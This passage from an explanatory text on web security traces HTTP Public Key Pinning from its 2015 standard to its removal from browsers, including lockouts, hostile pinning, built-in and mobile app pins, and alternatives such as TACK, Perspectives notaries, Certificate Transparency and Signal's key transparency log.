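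Somebody also had to maintain the list. Site owners who wanted pins in Chrome had to email Google, a process that Palmer (2011), in *Certificate Pinning via HSTS*, said "does not scale". Kranch and Bonneau found that, as of November 2014, Chrome had pins for only nine domains outside Google, not counting subdomains separately. The list still had an entry for Lavabit, an email service that had shut down in August 2013.

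Palmer and a colleague at Google proposed that sites themselves send their pins to the browser. The IETF published the resulting standard, *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015), as RFC 7469 in April 2015.

### The header

A web server sends headers, lines of information for the browser, along with each page. Suppose a newspaper at example.org sends this one, with two pins from the standard's own examples:

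```
Public-Key-Pins: max-age=5184000;
    pin-sha256="d6qzRu9zOECb90Uez27xWltNsj0e1Md7GkYYkVoZWmM=";
    pin-sha256="E9CZ9INDbd+2eRQozYqqbQ2yXLVKB9+xcprMF+44U1g="
```

Each pin is a SHA-256 hash of a public key together with a label for the key's type. If the hash left out the label, an attacker might get the browser to treat the same key data as a different kind of key, according to *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on Langley's blog ImperialViolet.

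A pin is a hash of the public key rather than the whole certificate, so it still matches when a site renews its certificate with the same key. A hash of the whole certificate would have to change at every renewal. Authorities reissue their own certificates too. Langley's example was StartSSL, which had two root certificates in circulation. A site that pinned one of those certificates would have failed in any browser that used the other.

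The max-age value is how long the browser should enforce the pins, given in seconds and equal here to 60 days. The count restarts each time the browser receives the header. Browsers could set an upper limit, and Evans and colleagues suggested about 60 days as a balance. With a shorter limit, people who rarely visit a site would lose their protection between visits, while a longer one would prolong the effects of a mistake.

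A site could add the instruction includeSubDomains to apply its pins to every name under its own. This could go wrong if another company ran shop.example.org with different keys and pins. A reader who visited the shop first would have no trouble, because the browser would store the shop's own pins. But if the reader visited the newspaper's site first, the browser would apply the newspaper's pins to the shop and refuse to connect.

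Leaving subdomains out of a pin was also risky. Browsers sent Twitter's and Facebook's login cookies to all of those sites' subdomains, but the sites' pins in Chrome didn't cover all of them. Kranch and Bonneau showed that an attacker with a false certificate for an unpinned subdomain could steal the cookies without triggering a pin failure.

Sites could test their pins with a second header, Public-Key-Pins-Report-Only. The browser checked the pins in it and reported any mismatch to an address the site had chosen, but it connected anyway. This was a good way to find a forgotten server with the wrong certificate. It was no use against attackers, because the browser didn't store these pins and a man in the middle could delete the header. Sites could also request reports through the ordinary header.

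Evans and colleagues advised sites to start in report-only mode, then set a max-age of minutes or hours, and lengthen it as they gained confidence. Kranch and Bonneau found 18 domains already sending the ordinary header in November 2014, before any browser supported it. Twelve had set it up securely. Five had a max-age of ten minutes or less, so their pins would have expired before most visitors came back.

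### The first visit and later ones

On a first visit, the browser has no pins for example.org, so it checks only the certificate. This is normally part of a chain, in which a root authority has signed an intermediate authority's certificate and the intermediate has signed the site's. If the chain is valid, the browser reads the header, but it stores the pins only if at least one matches a key in the chain and at least one doesn't.

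The first condition keeps a site from pinning only keys it isn't using. The second requires the site to pin a backup key, which the operator normally keeps offline in case the main one is lost or stolen.

On later visits, the browser checks the certificate as usual, then hashes every key in the chain and looks for a match with the stored pins. It has to ignore any certificate that isn't needed to connect the site to a root. Otherwise an attacker could satisfy the pin by attaching a copy of the real authority's certificate, which is public. If nothing matches, the browser closes the connection before requesting the page, and the user gets no button to continue.

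HPKP therefore combined TOFU with certificate authorities. The browser rejected an expired certificate even if its key was pinned, and it rejected a valid certificate from DigiNotar because none of the keys in the certificate's chain were pinned.

We can roughly estimate what the combination adds by keeping the earlier model's 0.001 chance of interception per connection and supposing a 1% chance (an invented figure) that the attacker has false certificates throughout. If the pins never expire between visits and rule out the attacker's certificates, the attacker succeeds only by intercepting a first visit with a false certificate.

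| What the browser relies on | Risk over 1,000 visits to one site | Risk over two visits to each of 500 sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate authorities | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| TOFU with strict refusal | 0.1% | 39% |
| HPKP | 0.001% | 0.39% |

HPKP is far safer than certificate authorities or trust on first use (TOFU) alone when someone visits the same site constantly. If they visit many sites twice each, it removes only about a third of the risk of relying on authorities alone, but it is still much safer than TOFU.

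A pinned page could also load scripts from a site without pins, and an attacker with a false certificate for that site could use the scripts to take over the page. Five of the nine non-Google domains with pins in Chrome loaded scripts or similar content this way.

### Authorities that users install themselves

The standard let browsers skip the pin check if the chain ended in a root that somebody had added to the computer. Some companies inspect their employees' web traffic with a device that acts as a man in the middle, and install its root key on every work computer so that browsers accept its certificates. Some antivirus programs, parental controls and debugging tools work the same way. Chrome let these roots override its built-in pins because, as ImperialViolet put it, "we cannot break in these situations".

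The exception gave attackers little extra power, since anyone who can install a root on a computer can usually tamper with the browser too. But it meant that HPKP didn't stop an employer from reading an employee's traffic. The site wouldn't find out, because browsers weren't supposed to report these cases.

### Which key to pin

A site could pin any key in its certificate chain. Pinning a key closer to the site's own certificate reduced the number of people who could issue a certificate the browser would accept, but it also made it easier for the site to lock out its visitors.

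| Pinned key | Whose false certificate would still pass | What the site has to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's own | Nobody's, unless they also have the site's secret key | Its secret key, or the backup |
| An intermediate authority's | That intermediate's | The ability to get certificates from that intermediate |
| A root authority's | That of any authority under the root | The ability to get certificates from some authority under the root |

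A pin on any of these keys would have stopped DigiNotar's certificate, as long as the site used a different authority. Pinning an intermediate or root also let the site replace its own key at any time, so Evans and colleagues recommended pinning authorities as a compromise.

A pin on a root key could match in some browsers and fail in others. GoDaddy's root key had an extra certificate from an older authority, Valicert, so that old browsers would accept it. Newer browsers recognised GoDaddy and ended the chain there, so a pin on Valicert's key would have matched only in old browsers.

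The few sites with built-in pins nearly all used the keys of certificate authorities. Of the 623 pinned keys that Kranch and Bonneau saw in use, only one belonged to a site's own certificate. Google could keep its pins narrow because it controlled the two intermediate keys it pinned. Most other sites depended on outside companies. Three-quarters of the active pin sets accepted the same DigiCert root key, so an intruder at DigiCert could have got past all of those sets.

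### When both keys are gone

Suppose the newspaper has pinned two keys of its own. One is on the server and the other is on a memory stick in the office safe. A reader visits on 1 March, and the browser stores both pins until 30 April. On 11 March, a fire destroys the server and the safe.

The newspaper can generate a new key and get a valid certificate for it the same day. New readers will be able to connect, but the browser of the reader who last visited on 1 March will refuse to connect for the remaining 50 days, because neither pin matches the new chain.

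The newspaper can't cancel the pins. A header with a max-age of zero tells browsers to delete them, but a browser accepts that header only over a connection that has passed the pin check. The reader can regain access before the pins expire by clearing them, if the browser has a setting for this and the reader can find it.

The most loyal readers are locked out the longest. Someone who read the paper on the morning of the fire has to wait 60 days, while someone who last visited in December can read it at once. A max-age of one day would have limited the lockout to a day, but it would also have left weekend-only readers unprotected.

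If the newspaper had pinned an authority's key as its backup, it could have bought a new certificate from that authority, and readers' browsers would have accepted it. For a site that preferred its own backup key, Evans and colleagues advised getting a certificate for that key in advance from a different authority and practising the switch. The browser couldn't enforce any of this. It received only a hash that matched nothing in the chain, so a site could meet the requirement with a made-up 44-character string and have no backup.

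A site could even use made-up pins to track people. It could send each visitor a different pin, then have the page load an image from a subdomain that would fail the pin check. The browser's failure report would include the made-up pin and so identify the visitor.

(The next section covers real lockouts, attackers who planted pins of their own, and the removal of HPKP from browsers.)

### TACK, the rival design

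In *Trust Assertions for Certificate Keys*, Marlinspike and Perrin (2013) proposed TACK, a design in which browsers pin a signing key that the site generates only for this purpose. The site uses this key to sign each of its servers' public keys, and a server presents the signature when a browser connects. TACK didn't require trust in certificate authorities, though a browser could still ask for a valid certificate.

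The newspaper could then change authorities or replace its server's key at any time, as long as it signed the new key. If somebody stole a server's key, the newspaper could also tell browsers to reject older signatures. Under HPKP, a change of authority or key had to fit the pins that readers' browsers had already stored.

TACK pins took effect gradually. On the first visit, the browser only noted the signing key. If it saw the same key on a later visit, it enforced the pin for as long as the time since the first visit, up to 30 days. A visit on day 10 set the pin for ten more days, and another on day 18 set it for 18 more. An attacker who controlled a café's network for an hour could therefore plant a false pin that lasted at most one more hour, whereas a single visit was enough to set an HPKP pin for 60 days. However, TACK gave users no protection until their second visit, and the protection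 was brief if that visit came soon after the first.

Losing the signing key could still lock readers out, but for no more than 30 days. To change signing keys safely, a site could use the old and new ones side by side for 60 days.

TACK needed changes to the TLS software on both client and server, while a site could adopt HPKP by adding a line to its web server's settings. HPKP also came from the Chrome team. The TACK draft expired in July 2013, and by late 2014 both Chrome and Firefox had announced plans to support HPKP.

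## Why browsers removed HPKP while some apps kept their pins

Chrome began to support HPKP in October 2014 and Firefox in January 2015, according to Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning*. By 2017, two of the three people who wrote the standard wanted to get rid of it. Several sites had locked out their own visitors, and an attacker could deliberately lock visitors out of a site. A decision by a certificate authority or browser company could also make pins stop matching.

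### A magazine locks out its readers

Between 21 and 25 October 2016, most people who tried to visit Smashing Magazine, a website for web designers, got a security warning instead. Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* explains what went wrong.

The magazine had been sending a header with three pins and a max-age of 365 days. When its certificate was about to expire, it generated a new key, got a certificate for that key, and replaced the old key's hash in the header with the new one's. The new header was correct, but returning visitors' browsers never received it. They still had the old pins, none of which matched the new certificate, so they closed the connection. The magazine couldn't go back to the old certificate because it had expired.

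At least one of the other two pins must have been a backup, or browsers would have ignored the header. Biilmann doesn't explain why the magazine couldn't use the backup.

A key doesn't expire with its certificate, so an authority could issue a new certificate for the old key if Smashing Magazine still had the private key. The magazine's *How To Issue A New SSL Certificate With An Old SSL Key* describes how its hosting company searched for it. The company had a copy, but nobody there knew the password protecting it. It then found a second copy on the web server. Servers rarely protect their keys with a password, since somebody would have to type it at every restart.

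Switching straight back to the old key would have locked out a different group, the people who had first visited during the outage.

| Last successful visit | Keys the browser accepts | Certificate for the new key | Certificate for the old key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new certificate | Old | Refused | Accepted |
| After the new certificate, before the repair | New | Accepted | Refused |
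| During the repair | Old and new | Accepted | Accepted |

The magazine therefore added the old key's pin to the header, cut the max-age to one day, and waited a few hours for people in the second row to come back. Then it installed a new certificate for the old key. Anyone in the second row who hadn't returned by then was locked out unless they cleared their pins or changed browsers. Their pins would last a year, or 60 days in browsers that applied the standard's suggested limit.

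A backup key makes recovery much easier for an operator who still has it. In *HPKP Messed up*, a thread on the forum of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, one site operator reports getting a new certificate for the backup key and installing it without further trouble.

Biilmann concludes that pinning is never worth the risk for a site that mainly publishes content, though it might be for a major bank or a site for whistleblowers. Suppose, with invented figures, that pins have a 1% chance per year of locking out a site's visitors and would stop one attack in 10,000 years. Pinning is then worthwhile only if an attack would do more than 100 times as much damage as a lockout. For a web magazine, a lockout may well do more damage than an attack.

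### Pins as a weapon

An attacker could use the same mechanism to cause a lockout deliberately, which the standard calls hostile pinning. After taking over a site's server or domain name, the attacker can get a valid certificate for their own key, which Let's Encrypt will issue automatically. They then send visitors a header that pins this key and a backup, both of which only they hold. When the owner regains control, those visitors' browsers refuse the owner's certificates.

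Bryant Zadegan and Ryan Lester called the attack RansomPKP in a talk at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences, because the attacker could offer to sell the owner the keys. If a site has 100,000 visitors a day and the attacker controls it for six hours, about 25,000 people could lose access for 60 days, even if the owner repairs the server the same afternoon.

SSH users can end up with an attacker's key too, but they can delete it from known_hosts. Few web users would know that their browser had stored pins, let alone how to clear them.

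Even sites that didn't use HPKP were at risk, because an attacker could supply the header. Helme, a security researcher who had spent years helping sites set up HPKP, pointed to a recent incident in which several domain names that served as name servers for all of .io had become available for anyone to register. A researcher noticed in time, but an attacker could have automatically redirected .io sites, obtained certificates for them and sent out hostile pins.

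Nobody seems to have carried out such an attack. In October 2017, Palmer wrote in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* that Chrome's developers knew of no confirmed or rumoured case. Helme hadn't seen one either, but knew of many sites that had locked themselves out. In August 2017, Helme had written in *I'm giving up on HPKP* that hostile pinning was much less of a concern than operators' own mistakes.

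### Decisions that site owners don't control

A site can look after its keys perfectly and still have trouble with its pins. In March 2016, GitHub's header pinned one root key from DigiCert, which its certificate used, and one from Symantec as a backup. Browsers stopped trusting Symantec's old roots in 2018, so any site that still relied on that backup would have found it useless. (GitHub had limited the possible damage by setting a max-age of 300 seconds. Netcraft called the policy "practically toothless", since it protected only people who had visited in the previous five minutes.)

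That same month, Let's Encrypt changed the intermediate certificate it used to sign customers' certificates, to work with old versions of Windows XP. More than 9% of the HPKP sites in Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* had pinned the old intermediate's key. These sites avoided locking out visitors because the new certificate happened to use the same key.

Palmer argued that site owners had no reliable way to choose pins. Browser and operating system makers decide which roots to trust, while certificate authorities decide which intermediates to use and which other authorities' keys to sign. A pin that matches in one browser may therefore fail in another, as with GoDaddy's root key.

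Pins also made it harder for browsers to stop trusting a bad authority. When a browser drops an authority, its customers have to move to another, and a site that has pinned the old one can't do so until its visitors' pins expire. The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree* reports that Ryan Sleevi, who also co-wrote the standard, made this argument in August 2017. Pins therefore gave browsers a reason to keep trusting the careless authorities that sites had adopted pins to guard against.

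### How many sites used it

Four measurements between 2014 and 2017 found very few sites using HPKP. Kranch and Bonneau looked for the header while the standard was still a draft. Netcraft surveyed web certificates, and Helme (2016) crawled the million most popular sites. The largest scan, reported in *Mission Accomplished?* by Amann, Gasser and colleagues, started from 193 million domain names and got usable web responses from about 28 million.

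| Source | Date | What it counted | Number with the header | Share set up properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kranch and Bonneau | November 2014 | A million popular domains | 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Netcraft | March 2016 | Web certificates | Under 4,100 (0.09%) | About two-thirds |
| Helme | August 2016 | A million popular sites | 375 | Not given |
| Amann and colleagues | April 2017 | 28 million domains | 6,181 (0.02%) | 86% had a valid pin |

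Another 76 sites in Helme's crawl sent only the report-only header, according to Palmer. The rows count different things, so the percentages don't show a trend.

HPKP's newness only partly explains its low adoption. Amann and colleagues found about 160 times as many domains using HSTS, an older header that makes browsers require an encrypted connection. HSTS is much safer for site operators because it works with any valid certificate. The median max-age was a year for HSTS and a month for HPKP, and a third of the sites using both headers set their pins to last only ten minutes.

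Many of the mistakes were basic. A quarter of the servers in Netcraft's survey gave only one pin, so browsers ignored the header. Others misspelled "pin-sha256" as "ping-sha256" or named a nonexistent hash function, "SHA245". The header on the page where the news organisation ProPublica receives confidential documents was missing its quotation marks. Amann and colleagues found sites that had copied the example pins from the standard.

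These errors left visitors no worse off than if the site had sent no header. Visitors were locked out only if the header was valid and the operator could no longer use the pinned keys, and a scan can't predict when that will happen. So the high error rate shows that operators found HPKP confusing, but it is weak evidence of how often they locked people out.

Some operators may have adopted HPKP mainly to get a good grade. Helme's free scanning service, securityheaders.io, gave its top mark, A+, only to sites with HPKP. He kept getting emails from people who had broken their sites, and proposed dropping the requirement.

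### Removal, and what replaced it

Specialist opinion quickly turned against HPKP. Ivan Ristić, who created a widely used test for web encryption, wrote in September 2016 that he feared HPKP might be dead. In August 2017, Palmer said that making it an internet standard had been a mistake. On 17 October, the certificate authority Entrust published *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), subtitled "No Longer a Good Idea". Ten days later, Palmer proposed removing HPKP from Chrome.

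Palmer aimed to remove HPKP in Chrome 67, due in May 2018, but Chrome didn't drop it until version 72, in January 2019. Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* gives low adoption, lockouts and hostile pinning as the reasons. Firefox turned off its support in January 2020. Microsoft's Edge had never supported HPKP, and Safari had never accepted pins from headers, because Apple thought sites could too easily lock out their users.

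Palmer suggested that sites use a different header, Expect-CT. It told browsers to accept a site's certificate only if it came with proof that it had been submitted to public transparency logs, which a later section explains. Browsers would therefore reject a false certificate that had been kept out of the logs. Any authority could still issue one that was logged, so the site's owner had to watch the logs for those. Mistakes were also easier to fix than with HPKP, because the site could supply the missing proof or get another certificate from any authority that logged its certificates.

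Chrome dropped Expect-CT too, in 2022, but only because the header had become redundant. Chrome began to require logging for all new public certificates in 2018, and the last of the older certificates expired in 2021.

### The case for keeping it

People objected to Palmer's proposal for nine months. Several complained that a log reveals a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, whereas a pin stops the first attempt to use it. With logs, the site's owner has to notice the entry and persuade the authority to revoke the certificate, and then browsers have to receive the revocation. Helme no longer supported HPKP, but he agreed that revocation didn't work reliably. Yoav Weiss, who voted for removal, doubted that site owners would call authorities they had never dealt with.

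Sleevi replied that logs had already exposed several cases of wrongly issued certificates, some of them malicious, and that blocking connections wasn't the right goal given all the threats together. Palmer answered that refusing to connect was both the strength of pinning and its weakness, because "people don't want to brick their sites."

The critics were right that logs don't protect the first victims. If an attacker reads a dissident's email on Monday, revoking the certificate on Thursday is too late. But mandatory logging covers every public website without any work by its owner, while in 2017 only about one domain in 4,500 sent pins.

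A commenter named jbash objected that logs suit big services like Google, since nobody will watch them for a small site. Sleevi pointed to free tools that email owners whenever a new certificate for their domain appears. Many owners won't sign up, but they are also unlikely to keep a backup key offline and practise switching to it. The commenter thought pinning was especially useful for routers and other equipment on private networks. But such networks often use their own certificate authority, and Chrome didn't enforce pins for roots that users had installed.

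jbash also thought the trial had been too short. The standard was only two and a half years old, and it seemed reasonable to give a technology like this 10 or 15 years. Another commenter, who managed dozens of websites, would test a new header for at least a year before using it for customers. Philip Jägenstedt, who also worked on Chrome, answered that "no issues resolve themselves by waiting", and that a web feature should eventually work in all browsers or none.

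Low adoption after such a short time is weak evidence against a feature that perhaps only a few hundred sites ever needed. Hostile pinning is a better argument for removal, because HPKP exposed every site to that risk to benefit the few that used pins. The risk was still theoretical in 2017, but the header's benefit was also hard to demonstrate. The best-known successes of pinning, including the detection of the DigiNotar attack and, in 2012, of a certificate that the Turkish authority TURKTRUST had issued by mistake, came from the pins built into Chrome.

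As a compromise, Lester proposed that browsers accept pins only if the site's certificate contained a mark showing that the certificate authority had checked that the owner understood the risks. This would have made hostile pinning harder. Palmer replied that it wouldn't make pins reliable, since even an authority can't be sure which certificate chain every browser will build.

Lester's company, Cyph, used the lockout deliberately. Its website pinned keys and then abandoned them, so a browser could no longer reach the server and had to keep running the copy of the program it had saved on the first visit. This was, in effect, TOFU for software. Sleevi objected that it depended mostly on an outdated browser feature for storing pages offline, which was also due for removal.

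### Pins that ship with the browser

Chrome removed the header but kept its built-in pins, which at the time covered Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox, Yahoo, the Tor anonymity project and a few others. Rick Byers, another Chrome developer, asked why these sites should keep a protection that nobody else could now get. Sleevi called the difference "an uneasy inconsistency" and the list an accident of history. Google didn't want to add more sites, but it couldn't freeze the list completely because sites already on it might need to update their pins, as Yahoo had just done because of changes at DigiCert and Symantec.

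Maciej Stachowiak of Apple explained that Safari used a built-in list of pins but not the HPKP header because a browser locked out of a site can still receive updates to the list.

But somebody has to keep sending those updates, and in September 2016 Mozilla failed to. Firefox automatically updates add-ons, small programs users install to extend the browser, from a Mozilla website. Mozilla had pinned that site's keys in Firefox so that a false certificate wouldn't be enough to deliver a malicious add-on (Mozilla, 2016).

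The built-in pins were meant to expire about 90 days after each release, and an automated process was supposed to keep moving the expiry date forward. Mozilla's developers worked out that this process had broken down while discussing a bug report, esmedudoit's *ESR-45/Tor Browser certificate pinning bypass* (2016). The pins expired on 3 September in the long-support edition of Firefox and on 10 September in the regular one, but the repaired versions weren't due until 20 September.

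During those 17 and 10 days, Firefox accepted any valid certificate for the add-on site. An attacker who had a fraudulent certificate and controlled a user's network could have taken over the browser if it had add-ons installed. Every Tor Browser user was vulnerable, because Tor Browser is based on the long-support edition and comes with add-ons. Mozilla knew of no such certificate. The Tor Project released its own fix four days before Mozilla's.

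A researcher known as movrcx found the lapse by trying an attack that should have failed. According to Duff (2016), in *Postmortem of the Firefox (and Tor Browser) Certificate Pinning Vulnerability Rabbit Hole*, most people dismissed the report because they assumed the test was faulty. The attack would have failed before 3 September or after the fix. Duff then found that the long-support edition had had the same lapse for more than five weeks in the summer of 2015, apparently without anyone noticing. On the existing schedule, the lapse would have recurred for three days in November 2016 and for five weeks from 17 December.

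Smashing Magazine's lockout was obvious within hours because readers couldn't reach the site. An expired pin can be more dangerous than a wrong one, but it is easy to miss because everything keeps working, as it did when Firefox's pins lapsed.

Mozilla couldn't make its pins permanent, because they would block connections from old versions of Firefox if the add-on site changed its keys. A developer suggested extending the expiry date by a month or two, accepting some lockouts in old browsers to avoid further gaps in pinning. For people who hadn't updated yet, Mozilla added an HPKP header to its update servers. Firefox checked for add-on updates every day, so it would receive the new pins at the next check unless an attacker intercepted that check.

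### Pins in mobile apps

Pins for web certificates are now most common in mobile apps. A bank that writes its own app knows which server the app will contact, so it can put the server's key in the app before anyone installs it. The bank can also change the pins through the app store.

Even so, early studies found that few apps did this. *To Pin or Not to Pin* (Oltrogge et al., 2015) analysed 639,283 Android apps and judged that pinning would suit 11,547 of them, but only 45 used it. Only about a quarter of the developers who responded to the researchers' survey understood what pinning was.

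Pradeep and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Certificate Pinning in Android & iOS*, ran apps and inspected their code, and found considerably more pinning than other recent studies. They studied 5,079 apps, including popular and randomly chosen ones from both app stores. Depending on the sample, between 0.9% and 8% of Android apps and between 2.5% and 11% of iPhone apps pinned at least one connection. Even the lowest of these figures is more than 20 times the share of popular websites with HPKP in 2016. They also point out that pinning has a drawback for users, because it can hide an app's data collection from people who want to inspect its traffic.

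Google advises Android developers against pinning, because an app stops working if its server moves to a different authority and the user hasn't installed an update. It advises developers who pin anyway to include a backup key. DigiCert, whose root keys were among the most popular pins, also advises its customers not to pin.

### Certificates that last 47 days

Pinning a server's own key is about to become harder. In 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to shorten the maximum lifetime of public web certificates. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Sites will then have to renew about eight times a year. AppViewX's *How to Fix an Expired SSL Certificate* already lists mobile apps pinned to the old certificate among the things that break after a renewal.

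Pinning the public key instead of the whole certificate avoids this only if the server keeps its key, and renewal software often generates a new one each time. Netcraft noted in 2016 that the standard Let's Encrypt program did so by default.

Suppose an app pins the server's current key and the next one, and the server changes keys at every certificate renewal. A copy of the app works until the server retires the second key. That gives the user two full certificate lifetimes if they install the app just after a key change, but only one if they install it just before.

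| Certificate lifetime | How long the app keeps working without an update |
| --- | --- |
| 398 days | 398 to 796 days |
| 200 days | 200 to 400 days |
| 47 days | 47 to 94 days |

If someone leaves a phone in a drawer for three months, the app could stop connecting. A developer can avoid this by pinning several future keys, but then has to generate them well in advance and keep them all safe. Keeping one key for years is simpler, but it gives a thief more time to use a stolen copy. Helme disliked HPKP partly because it discouraged operators from changing keys.

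The developer could also pin an authority's key, which doesn't change at each renewal, but that has the same drawbacks as under HPKP.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also weaken the case for pinning somewhat, although many attacks need only a day. An attacker who wants to keep intercepting traffic must replace a false certificate more often if it lasts 47 days rather than 398, and each new one must appear in public logs to work in Chrome.

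### Does it help to control both ends?

A common explanation is that apps kept their pins because the same organisation runs both the app and the server. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, tells developers not to pin unless they control both and can update the pins securely.

Google fits this explanation best. It makes Chrome, runs most of its own servers, and runs the certificate authority it pinned, so it needed only two pins in 2014. Twitter, which relied on outside companies, had one set of 21 pins and another of 42. Kranch and Bonneau matched only eight of the 67 keys in Chrome's pin file to certificates that sites were using. Most of the rest were probably there in case a site needed to switch to them.

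Mozilla controlled both ends of the connection and still let its pins lapse. GitHub also controlled both ends in 2023, but its correction after the SSH key leak didn't reach everyone who used its code-fetching component. Facebook and Twitter didn't control Chrome, but their pins worked there for years because Google maintained the pin list and distributed it with each update.

Common ownership is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, though it makes it easier for the people who change the keys to warn the people who maintain the pins. The new pins must still reach users in time, by a route that the old pins can't block. HPKP had no such route, because a browser could learn a site's new pins only over a connection that satisfied the old ones. This is why Smashing Magazine still couldn't reach its readers after publishing a correct header.

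Apps have that route through the app store, but only for users who install updates. A copy that is never updated will eventually either stop enforcing its pins, as Firefox did, or stop connecting.

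## Outside witnesses: notaries, transparency logs and auditors

When a server's key doesn't match the pin, the client has only the stored key and the new one, and neither shows whether the server's owner made the change. The client can learn more from the keys that other computers receive. If machines in Tokyo and Toronto also receive the new key from files.example.org, the owner has probably replaced it. If they still receive the old one, somebody is probably interfering with the client's connection.

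Wendlandt and colleagues turned this idea into a working system, Perspectives, in 2008. It uses servers called notaries, placed in different parts of the internet. Each notary regularly connects to SSH and web servers as an ordinary client would, collects the key and disconnects. It keeps a signed history of the keys it has collected and when. A client requests these histories only when it has no matching key stored, either at first contact or after a key change. The client, not the notaries, then decides whether to accept the key, using its own rule.

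### Quorum and quorum duration

Suppose the client asks n notaries and sets a threshold q. A key has quorum at a given moment if at least q of the n notaries report that the server was using it then. The key has a quorum duration of d if it has had quorum at every moment from d ago until now. The q notaries don't have to be the same ones throughout.

For example, files.example.org changed its key 40 days ago, and a laptop that has never connected to the site queries five notaries about the key. Notaries A, B and C have seen the key for all 40 days. D was out of order until three days ago, and E has been offline for the past ten days.

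| Threshold q | Quorum duration of the key |
| --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 40 days |
| 4 of 5 | 3 days |
| 5 of 5 | No quorum, because E is offline |

With q = 4, the key lost quorum while D and E were both down, so the count restarted when D came back. A client that requires four notaries to agree for one day accepts the key, but one that requires a week refuses it, even though the key is genuine.

If an attacker on a café's wireless network gives the laptop a false key, all the working notaries still receive the real one, so the false key has no quorum. If the attacker is next to the server instead, every notary receives the false key too, and it reaches quorum. But if the attack began six hours ago, the false key's quorum duration is only six hours, and a client that requires a day will reject it.

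Notaries help most at first contact. If 90% of attackers are on the user's side of the network (a made-up figure), notaries cut the risk for a user with 500 servers from the earlier 39% to about 5%, even without a minimum duration.

Notaries can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a client requires a duration of one day, the notaries detect key changes promptly, and the user logs in to each server once a week. About six out of seven legitimate new keys will then be more than a day old when the client first receives them, and it can accept them without asking the user. With the earlier figures of 1,000 legitimate changes per attack and five minutes per check, the user would spend about 12 hours on checks for each attack caught, instead of 83.

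The drawback is that the client refuses a new server, or one that recently changed its key, until the key is old enough. Wendlandt and colleagues' Firefox extension let users choose between high and medium security, each with a different minimum key age. Experts could also see the notaries' findings and decide for themselves.

### What an attacker would have to control

An attacker who breaks into a notary could try to rewrite its history so that a new key appears to be 40 days old. To prevent this, other notaries, called shadow servers, keep copies of each notary's records. A client can require a chosen number of shadow servers to confirm every history it receives. If the copies conflict, the client ignores that notary and has signed evidence against it.

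Wendlandt and colleagues worked out what an attacker could achieve by controlling different parts of the system.

| What the attacker controls | TOFU, if the user accepts without checking | Perspectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's connection | Accepts the false key | Detects the attack |
| The server's connection | Accepts the false key | Detects attacks shorter than the required duration |
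| The user's connection and fewer than q notaries | Accepts the false key | Detects the attack |
| The user's connection and at least q notaries | Accepts the false key | Detects attacks shorter than the required duration |
| Either connection and at least q + qr notaries | Accepts the false key | Accepts the false key |
| Notaries only | Unaffected | Never accepts a false key, but may refuse a real one |

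With q = 4 and one shadow per notary, an attacker would have to take over eight notaries as well as a connection, assuming the group is large enough. If there were only five notaries, they would have to shadow each other, and the attacker would need to take over fewer.

The last row of the table shows a weakness that TOFU doesn't have. If a client needs four of five notaries to agree, an attacker anywhere on the internet can stop it from accepting new keys by disabling two of them, though stored keys continue to work. A lower threshold makes this attack harder, but it also reduces the number of notaries an attacker has to corrupt to get a false key accepted.

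Notaries need little computing power or bandwidth. In tests, a then-current server checked 195 keys a second and signed the results, while a three-year-old PC managed 26. At half load, the server could handle 8.4 million checks a day and the PC 1.1 million. A million checks a day would use less than 213 kilobits per second in each direction. Wendlandt and colleagues used a modified OpenSSH client at their university for nearly a year and found the extra delay negligible.

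The released version left out the shadow servers, partly because one trusted group ran all the notaries. A notary began monitoring a server only when a client first queried it about that server, so the first client to ask got no history. Notaries also can't reach a server behind an office firewall, and a client's queries reveal to them which servers it wants to connect to.

### Logging certificates and keys

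Chrome chose Certificate Transparency (CT), a logging system, over HPKP. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome checks for these promises. CT helps detect false certificates but doesn't prevent their use. The logs don't check whether a certificate is legitimate, so the owner of example.org has to spot a false one, possibly after an attacker has used it.

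The same arrangement would work badly for a messaging app. To be sure of finding every entry about one name, someone has to read the whole log, and a public log of Signal accounts would reveal who uses Signal. Key transparency adapts the idea for such apps. Its two main improvements, as described in *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), are that a user can search the log efficiently for one person's entries and that the operator can limit who sees them.

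Signal introduced its version, Automatic Key Verification, on 11 August 2026. Whenever somebody registers, recreates an account or changes their phone number or username, Signal adds an entry to the end of a log. A program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the tree head. Changing any entry changes the tree head.

A phone can check an entry without downloading the whole log. In a log of eight entries, the server sends the entry and three hashes, and the phone uses them to recompute the tree head. In a log of a billion entries, the phone needs about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) describes a similar proof that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

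A separate tree sorts the accounts into an index, so a phone can quickly find one or get proof that it isn't there. The index changes with every new entry, and the log records a hash of each version. Signal scrambles phone numbers, usernames and keys before adding them to these trees, so outsiders who check the trees can't read that data.

### Finding the same entry

Suppose the log has 100 entries and Alice's only one is number 37. To find it, Bob's app looks at the index as it stood after entry 50. Alice is in that edition, so her entry must be number 50 or earlier. She isn't in edition 25, so it must be later than that. Editions 37, 31, 34, 35 and 36 narrow it down to 37, after seven steps in all. A log of a billion entries takes about 30 steps. (Signal's server does the searching, but it has to send proofs for every step, and Bob's phone checks them. The real procedure is also more complicated,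 because people can change keys several times.)

Phones search this way partly for speed and partly so that Alice's phone checks the entries that Bob's phone relies on. Her phone follows the same steps when it looks up its own key. If Bob's phone could search in a different order, the server might be able to hide a false entry where his phone would find it and hers wouldn't.

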